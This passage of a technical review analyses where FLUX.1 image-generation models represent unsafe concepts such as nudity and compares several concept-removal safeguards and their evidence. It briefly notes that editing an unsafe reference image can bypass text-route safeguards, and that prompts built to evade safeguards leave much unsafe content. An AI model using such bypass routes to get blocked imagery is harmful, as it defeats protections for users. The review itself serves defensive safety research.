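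Random rotations reduced blood 80% as much as the learned rotations did, and Van Gogh's style 91% as much. These concepts seem to be fragile, so their disappearance is weak evidence of which heads represent them. This fits an earlier observation by Yang and colleagues, who randomly changed the position codes of the text tokens. Simple subjects survived, but nudity, violence and certain artistic styles often failed to appear. The researchers suggest that complex concepts depend more on these codes, whether or not the concepts are unsafe.

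In another control, Yang and colleagues randomly rotated different groups of heads. Rotating all the heads degraded the picture, which they give as the reason for changing only the selected ones. This result shows that many other heads matter for picture quality, but not that unsafe content depends only on the selected heads. Testing that would require rotating an equal number of unselected heads from the same blocks by the same amounts, then counting the unsafe pictures.

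The rotations learned on FLUX.1 [dev] also transferred to FLUX.1 [schnell]. They lowered [schnell]'s rate on the researchers' own prompts from 41.9% to 23.6%, while rotations learned on [schnell] itself lowered it to 14.6%. Both versions are distilled from FLUX.1 [pro], and the heads apparently kept similar roles in each.

### Heads that attend to an unsafe word

*What Concepts Lie Within?* selects heads by attention instead. It measures each head's sensitivity to a chosen word by averaging the attention weights of the 5% of image tokens that attend most to that word. Using only these tokens prevents the background from diluting the score when the object fills a small part of the picture.

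On 1,500 prompts about 100 kinds of ordinary object, the most sensitive 5% of heads accounted for 78.2% of the total sensitivity. For nudity, the sensitive heads lay mainly in blocks 6–27, which include most of the double-stream blocks and the first single-stream blocks. This range overlaps with the blocks that determined the object in SplitFlux. The nudity result comes from a single prompt, so the exact range may not hold for others.

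The researchers then set the attention from image tokens to the unsafe word to zero in some of the heads. In the published example, doing this in the most sensitive 5% (about 68 heads) removed the nudity, even though CLIP's pooled vector still contained the word. The pooled vector therefore couldn't produce the nudity by itself in this case. Zeroing the attention in the least sensitive 99% of heads didn't remove the nudity, so the remaining 14 or so heads were enough to produce it. This is only one example, so it doesn't show how often so few heads are enough.

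The pattern of sensitivities across all 1,368 heads can be used to identify a word. A classifier that matched each pattern to the most similar known one identified the correct object out of 100 in 98.73% of cases. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the network receives the word as input and each word has its own key vector, so the pattern only has to identify the word, not anything in the picture.

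The safeguard built on these fingerprints compares each text token with stored examples of unsafe and safe concepts:

risk = similarity to the nearest unsafe concept − similarity to the nearest safe concept

If the result is positive, the method subtracts 50 times the risk from the token's attention scores. A risk of 0.1 lowers a score by 5, which divides its exponential in the softmax by about 148.

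In heads especially sensitive to the unsafe concept, the method gives less weight to similarity with safe concepts, which raises the risk there, so more tokens count as risky. With this adjustment and the risk multiplied by 50, 45.9% of the detections remained. Without the adjustment, 56.8% remained even with the risk multiplied by 300. The researchers credit the adjustment with directing the suppression to the right heads. But it also affects tokens that the basic rule would leave alone, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of choosing heads from the effect of choosing tokens.

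The method also worked on Qwen-Image, where it reduced the count to 38.0%. It is less effective on prompts whose words look harmless individually but together describe an unsafe scene. A safeguard that scores tokens separately can easily miss such a scene. On four sets of prompts designed to evade safeguards, between 28% and 69% of the unsafe content remained.

The fingerprint is available very early. Measuring it only once, before generation proper began, left 43.2% of the detections, while using only the latest step's measurement left 49.6%. The difference is only seven detections, but it suggests that waiting doesn't help.

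### Routes from the prompt and from a reference picture

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), largely the same team that developed SafeRoPE, studied how unsafe content enters a picture during editing. In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, they compared FLUX.1 [dev] with FLUX.1 Kontext, the editing version. For each pair of token groups, they averaged the attention weights over all tokens in both groups, the relevant blocks and ten prompts.

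In generation from a prompt, the flow from text tokens to image tokens was strong in the first three denoising steps, and attention among image tokens dominated afterward. In editing, the flow from reference tokens to image tokens dominated until the last few steps, when attention among image tokens took over. The instruction text had a smaller role.

Yang and colleagues conclude that unsafe content from a prompt enters the image at the start, and the image tokens then spread and refine it among themselves. An unsafe reference image keeps supplying content through most of the edit. A safeguard that weakens only the text tokens would leave this second route open. They show that after nudity has been removed from the text route, a user can still obtain it by editing an unsafe reference image.

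The averages can be misleading because the groups differ in size. Suppose an image token gives 20% of its attention to 512 text tokens and 80% to 4,096 image tokens. The average weight is 0.20 / 512 = 0.00039 per text token and 0.80 / 4,096 = 0.00020 per image token. The text seems twice as important by this measure, although it receives only a fifth of the attention. The comparison between reference tokens and image tokens doesn't have this problem if both pictures are the same size.

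The printed formula also takes its queries from the first group and its keys from the second, so the flow "from text to image" would measure how much text tokens attend to image tokens. That attention moves information from image to text. This is probably a notation error, since the rest of the analysis assumes that the information moves from text to image.

A more basic limitation is that the measurements are of attention in general, so the conclusion about unsafe content is an inference. For generation from prompts, that conclusion fits the timing Mazur and colleagues found when they suppressed text features for cats.

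In editing, the direct flow may not be the only route for reference content. If Kontext also passes some of it through the text tokens, as FLUX.2 does with colour and style, then some content that seems to come from the text originated in the reference image. Information about nudity might take both routes, because a short phrase can describe nudity in general, while the details depend on the reference's pixels.

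In the same measurements, Yang and colleagues found that tokens in double-stream blocks attend mainly to others of their own kind, while single-stream blocks have much more attention between text and image. This suggests that the double-stream blocks, which Xue and colleagues associate with cross-modal binding in SafeDIG, are the ones with less exchange between the two. However, an average over all heads and tokens would hide a few specialised heads in these blocks, such as those in blocks 6–18 that respond to an unsafe word.

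Yang and colleagues protect both routes at once by looking for unsafe content in the picture itself. They generate unsafe pictures, use a segmentation model to outline the unclothed regions, and store the attention outputs of the patches in those regions. During a new generation or edit, they compare each patch's attention output with the stored ones, much as ConceptAttention compares patches with concept tokens. They then restrict information flow to and from the patches that match.

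The method reportedly removed the target concept from 91% of generated pictures and 77% of edited ones. The rate may be lower for editing because the reference picture keeps supplying content, but editing is also a different task with a different model. An attention knockout could test the first explanation by blocking image tokens from attending to an unsafe reference picture, only in the first few steps in one run and only in the later steps in another. If the reference matters throughout, the unsafe content should remain after the early block and weaken under the late one.

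## What removing a concept reveals about where it was

Methods for removing a concept can also test whether it is localised. If FLUX.1 represented nudity in only one place, a small change there should remove it from the pictures and spare everything else, while an equally small change elsewhere should leave it in place. Researchers have removed concepts from FLUX.1 at four places: the attention weights, the word vectors that enter the text encoders, the text tokens between blocks, and the velocity the model outputs.

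### Why methods for U-Nets don't carry over

Most removal methods date from the U-Net versions of Stable Diffusion, where the cross-attention layers were an obvious target. The key and value matrices in these layers processed only the fixed text encoding, so an edit could make them map the vector for "nude" to the output for "clothed". The image features then received little information from the word "nude" that could produce nudity.

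A multimodal diffusion transformer has no separate cross-attention layer. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) says this causes "concept residue", the partial survival of a concept after an edit designed for U-Nets. The text tokens also change from block to block, so the edit has no fixed input to redirect. In the single-stream blocks, an edit aimed at the word would affect the image tokens too.

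T5 also complicates methods that compare text vectors to find related concepts. When Fan and colleagues searched T5's vocabulary of over 30,000 entries for the closest matches to "nude", they got "lean", "deer" and "girl". They therefore asked GPT-4o to choose the unrelated concepts that training should protect.

The switch from predicting noise to predicting velocity is a smaller obstacle. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) left ESD, a well-known method, out of their FLUX tests because it works on predicted noise. But Fan and colleagues adapted ESD by putting velocities into its training formula.

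### Training the text queries and keys

In EraseAnything++, the model learns to give a new velocity for prompts that contain the unwanted concept c:

target = v(∅) − η·(v(c) − v(∅))

The training target is the guidance formula with a negative scale, −η. With η = 2 and velocities of −3 for the prompt and −2 for empty text, the target is −2 − 2 × (−1) = 0. This is further from the prompt's velocity than the empty-text velocity is, so training moves the model away from the concept. A second term in the loss penalises attention to the concept's word. Other terms penalise changes to the output for unrelated prompts, and their weight rises when those changes exceed a set tolerance.

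Fan and colleagues train only LoRA additions to the matrices that produce text queries and text keys in the double-stream blocks. These additions amount to less than 0.01% of the model's parameters, mainly because LoRA uses few weights by design, so the percentage doesn't show that nudity occupies a tiny part of the network. A LoRA of rank 4 on a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix has 4 × (3,072 + 3,072) = 24,576 weights. Adding one to each of the two matrices in all 19 double-stream blocks would take about 930,000 weights, or 0.008% of the total.

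On the 4,703 prompts of I2P, NudeNet found 605 exposed body parts in the unmodified FLUX.1 [dev] model's pictures and 182 after training. An earlier version, EraseAnything, left 199. Excluding bellies, armpits and feet, the count fell from 228 to 58. Pictures for ordinary captions changed little on average, with FID rising from 21.32 to 21.67 and CLIP score falling from 30.87 to 30.35.

The method leaves the text value matrices unchanged, so a word's token still has content to pass on. It changes the text keys, which affect how much attention the word receives, and the text queries, which affect what the text tokens take from the image and from each other. The single-stream blocks also keep their weights, although in *SplitFlux* the prompt given to those blocks determined the object. The training must therefore work by changing the tokens that reach those blocks. It seems to keep nudity from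 passing from text to image without deleting what the later blocks would need to draw it.

### Replacing the word before the transformer sees it

Closed-form edits calculate new weights directly from a formula, in seconds and without training. The best-known method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), looks for a matrix W that sends the target's vector c to where the old matrix W₀ sent a harmless substitute c*, while leaving the vectors p of other concepts nearly unchanged:

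minimise ‖Wc − W₀c*‖² + sum over protected concepts of ‖Wp − W₀p‖²

This is a compromise, so it can degrade protected concepts whose vectors resemble the target's. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues make protection a strict condition. They write W = W₀ + ΔW and allow only changes where ΔW·p = 0 for the vector p of every protected concept.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, W₀ leaves vectors unchanged, the target is (1, 1), and the only protected concept is (1, 0). If (1, 0) is also the harmless substitute, the solution matrix keeps the first number and sets the second to zero. This changes the target to (1, 0) and leaves the protected concept as it was.

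In Stable Diffusion 1.4, they applied this kind of edit to the attention layers. In FLUX, they applied it to the embedding layers of the text encoders, which give each word fragment its first vector. They removed ten objects, one at a time, and checked with an image classifier how often the pictures still showed them:

| FLUX | Removed object still recognised | Average loss on the other nine objects |
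|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 90.6% | |
| UCE | 23.9% | 2.2 points |
| Double projections | 1.0% | 0.6 points |

UCE's results varied widely around the average. UCE removed five of the ten objects completely, but golf balls still appeared in 76% of the images that should not have contained them.

The double-projection edit removed its targets almost perfectly and did very little damage, without changing the image generator. FLUX still had all the weights it uses to draw a church, but the text encoder no longer gave it the information that the prompt asked for one. A precise removal can therefore block access to a concept without locating where the concept is stored, contrary to what the localisation test assumes.

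### Steering the text tokens between blocks

*SHIFT* leaves all weights as they are and changes activations during generation. For nudity, the researchers wrote 135 pairs of prompts such as "a girl on a beach" and "a girl on a beach, nudity". They recorded the text tokens after each double-stream block, averaged the difference between the two versions and scaled it to length 1, which gave a direction d for each token position. During generation, they subtract it and restore the token's original length:

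h ← h − α·d

The strength α depends on how closely CLIP's vector for the prompt resembles its vector for the concept, and on a classifier's estimate of whether the concept is present in the text tokens. The method also steers CLIP's pooled vector. On FLUX.1 [dev], it reduced detections from 605 to 152. Directions computed on FLUX.1 [schnell] worked about as well on [dev], reducing detections to 156.

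The directions capture more than the presence of a particular word. Only 72 of the I2P prompts name nudity in any form, and on the others detections still fell from an estimated 544 to 146. A direction computed from the name "Snoopy" also worked on "Charlie Brown's dog".

The directions may also capture something less specific than their labels suggest. Those for different kinds of unsafe content, such as violence and self-harm, had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, so steering against one is nearly the same as steering against another. This could reflect a general representation of harm, but the directions may also partly represent the longer prompt, because the researchers built all these pairs by adding a comma and a term to the same 135 prompts. Adding a harmless term instead, as in "a girl on a beach, sunlight", would show how much the extra length contributes.

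#### Comparing places within the network

*SHIFT* comes closest to comparing sites directly. One test used steering to remove Snoopy from FLUX.1 [schnell]'s pictures at different depths, counted from 0. The last column shows how much pictures of Mickey Mouse, which should have stayed the same, differed from the originals. Steering the pooled vector alone had some effect, and the other rows appear to include that steering too.

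| What was steered | CLIP score for Snoopy | Change in Mickey pictures (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.0 | |
| Pooled vector only | 26.5 | 25.0 |
| Also text tokens, blocks 0–6 | 21.7 | 43.4 |
| Also text tokens, blocks 6–12 | 24.9 | 33.9 |
| Also text tokens, blocks 12–18 | 26.2 | 28.2 |
| Also text tokens, all 19 blocks | 18.7 | 51.7 |

Steering the early blocks removed the most, and steering the last seven added almost nothing to the pooled vector's effect. But early changes have an advantage because more blocks follow them. The steering strength also has a fixed scale, so if the text vectors grow longer with depth, the same subtraction turns them less in later blocks. The results therefore don't establish that Snoopy is in the early blocks.

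Classifiers trained on the text tokens at the first denoising step detected Snoopy perfectly after every double-stream block, and sexual content nearly as well, even after the blocks where steering had little effect. The differences in steering's effect between blocks therefore don't show where a concept is present.

A second test compared steering the output of attention in each block with steering the token after the block. Steering only the attention output leaves whatever the token already contained. If a token enters with a strength of 5 for nudity and attention adds 1, cancelling the addition still leaves 5, whereas steering after the block can cancel all 6. Both methods still suppressed Snoopy equally well, with CLIP scores of 18.6 and 18.7, but steering after the block changed pictures of five other subjects less. Their average FID from the originals was 43, compared with 59 for attention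 steering.

For nudity, steering after the block also did less damage, but it is hard to tell how much less because the paper reports two different FIDs for the attention variant on ordinary captions. They are 33.9 and 68.7, for what seem to be the same settings and the same 122 detections.

### Correcting only the velocity

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, don't change anything inside the network. At each denoising step, they run FLUX.1 [dev] three times on the same latent: with the user's prompt, with the unwanted concept and with a harmless "anchor". They reverse the sign of the velocities so that they point from noise towards the picture. If w stands for such a velocity, the direction from the unwanted concept to the anchor is

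Δ = w(anchor) − w(unwanted)

The projection of the user's velocity on this direction shows how far it leans towards the anchor or, if negative, towards the unwanted concept:

s = w(user) · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The method makes a correction only if s is below a threshold τ:

w ← w(user) + γ·(τ − s)·Δ / ‖Δ‖

In the main experiments, γ is 3 and τ is −15. Suppose the direction of Δ is (1, 0) and the user's velocity is (−20, 5). Then s = −20, which is 5 below τ, so the correction is 3 × 5 = 15 and the new velocity is (−5, 5). A velocity of (−10, 5) would stay unchanged because its s, −10, is above τ.

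This lowered the count on I2P from 605 to 146. On ordinary captions, FID rose from 21.32 to 21.70 and the CLIP score fell from 30.87 to 30.04. Generating an image took 16.4 seconds instead of 5.5.

The threshold matters a great deal. Without it, and with a lower γ of 2, the method left only 22 nudity detections, the lowest count, but FID rose to 41.54. This version was the least selective and presumably removed nudity partly by degrading the images.

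How well a method preserves other concepts also seems to depend on the model and settings. When Zhang, Zhong and colleagues removed single objects from FLUX.1 [dev], a classifier still recognised the other objects in 86.3% of cases. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, found that the same method preserved the other objects only 19.4% of the time on FLUX.1 [schnell].

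This method leaves the network's representation of nudity in place and depends on it. At every step, FLUX.1 has to predict the velocity for the unwanted concept so that the correction can oppose it. If the model lost the concept, that prediction would no longer give the correction the right direction to oppose.

### Similar counts at different places

The nudity tests used the same prompts and detector, so their results can stand side by side:

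| Method on FLUX.1 [dev] | What it changes | Body parts detected | FID, before and after | CLIP score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EraseAnything++ | Text query and key matrices | 605 → 182 | 21.32 → 21.67 | 30.87 → 30.35 |
| UCE, as tested by Fan and colleagues | Weights, by formula | 605 → 173 | 21.32 → 30.71 | 30.87 → 24.56 |
| *SHIFT*, with directions from [schnell] | Text tokens and pooled vector | 605 → 156 | 35.83 → 35.00 | 30.91 → 30.69 |
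| *Differential Vector Erasure* | Velocity | 605 → 146 | 21.32 → 21.70 | 30.87 → 30.04 |

The FID values for *SHIFT* come from 5,000 captions and the others from 10,000, so only the change within each row is meaningful. The later studies copied the 605 from a single measurement, so differences in their set-ups could distort the reductions.

The methods' ranking means little. A count of about 170 would vary by roughly 13 through chance if detections were independent, and by more in practice because one picture can show several body parts. UCE's low count is also less impressive than it looks, because its pictures no longer matched even harmless captions well. When bellies, armpits and feet are excluded, UCE and EraseAnything++ each left 58 detections.

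In the table, three different interventions removed 70–76% of the detections with little average damage to ordinary pictures. SafeDIG, which acts on block outputs, and SafeRoPE, which acts on the queries and keys of selected heads, also reduced unsafe content. Because the interventions are so different, they can't all have targeted a single place where nudity is stored.

Experiments that remove the same concept at different places in a model can all succeed if the concept has to pass through several stages to reach the picture. Suppose there are four stages, each of which normally passes on the concept at full strength, and a detector finds the concept in the picture only if at least 0.6 of that strength arrives. Halving the strength at any one stage leaves 0.5, so the detector finds nothing. Four research teams could each halve the strength at a different stage and conclude that they had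 found the concept's location, when each had found only a place where it can be interrupted.

### When less damage is evidence

The evidence that a concept is localised is stronger when a study compares the chosen site with others. If a change at one site suppresses the concept, that shows only that the change is sufficient. If the same change at random sites fails, or does more damage for the same suppression, the chosen site has a special role in producing the concept, even if it doesn't store it.

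The SafeRoPE tests and Zarei and colleagues' retraining of five blocks both lack this comparison. *SHIFT*'s comparison of sites within a block is more useful because suppression was equal at both sites, so a weaker intervention can't explain the smaller side effects of steering after the block. This result supports steering there, but both sites were in the same blocks and the same text stream.

To test location in the weights, an experiment could train the same LoRA additions on five blocks that a localisation method ranks highly and on several random sets of five. Each version would be adjusted until all of them reduced nudity equally, and then compared for damage to other pictures. If the selected blocks caused as much damage as the random ones, the small number of changed parameters would not be evidence of where the concept was.

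The studies agree more clearly on when a concept can be stopped, which is mainly in the early steps. In *SHIFT*, steering during the first two of four steps lowered Snoopy's score to 18.8, almost as far as steering throughout. Steering during the last two left it at 26.5, the same as steering the pooled vector alone. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues corrected the velocity in only the first 8 of 28 steps and achieved 86% of the full reduction in nudity, with 212 detections left. One method acts on text tokens and the other on the network's output, so the agreement is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of either site. Mazur and colleagues found the same timing when they suppressed features for cats.

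### Blocked or deleted

*SHIFT* and *Differential Vector Erasure* leave the original weights in place, so switching either method off restores the concept. The edit to the embedding layers also leaves the image generator unchanged. EraseAnything++ does change the generator's weights, but its low count means only that the usual prompts no longer lead to nudity. Concepts that seem lost can sometimes return, so a blocked output does not prove that the network has lost its representation of the concept.

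Researchers could test this by giving the edited model noised photographs that contain the concept, as in ConceptAttention's segmentation tests, and training probes on its image tokens. If the probes detected the concept as well as before the edit, the model would still represent it despite no longer generating it. If they failed, the edit had probably changed the representation as well as the route to it.
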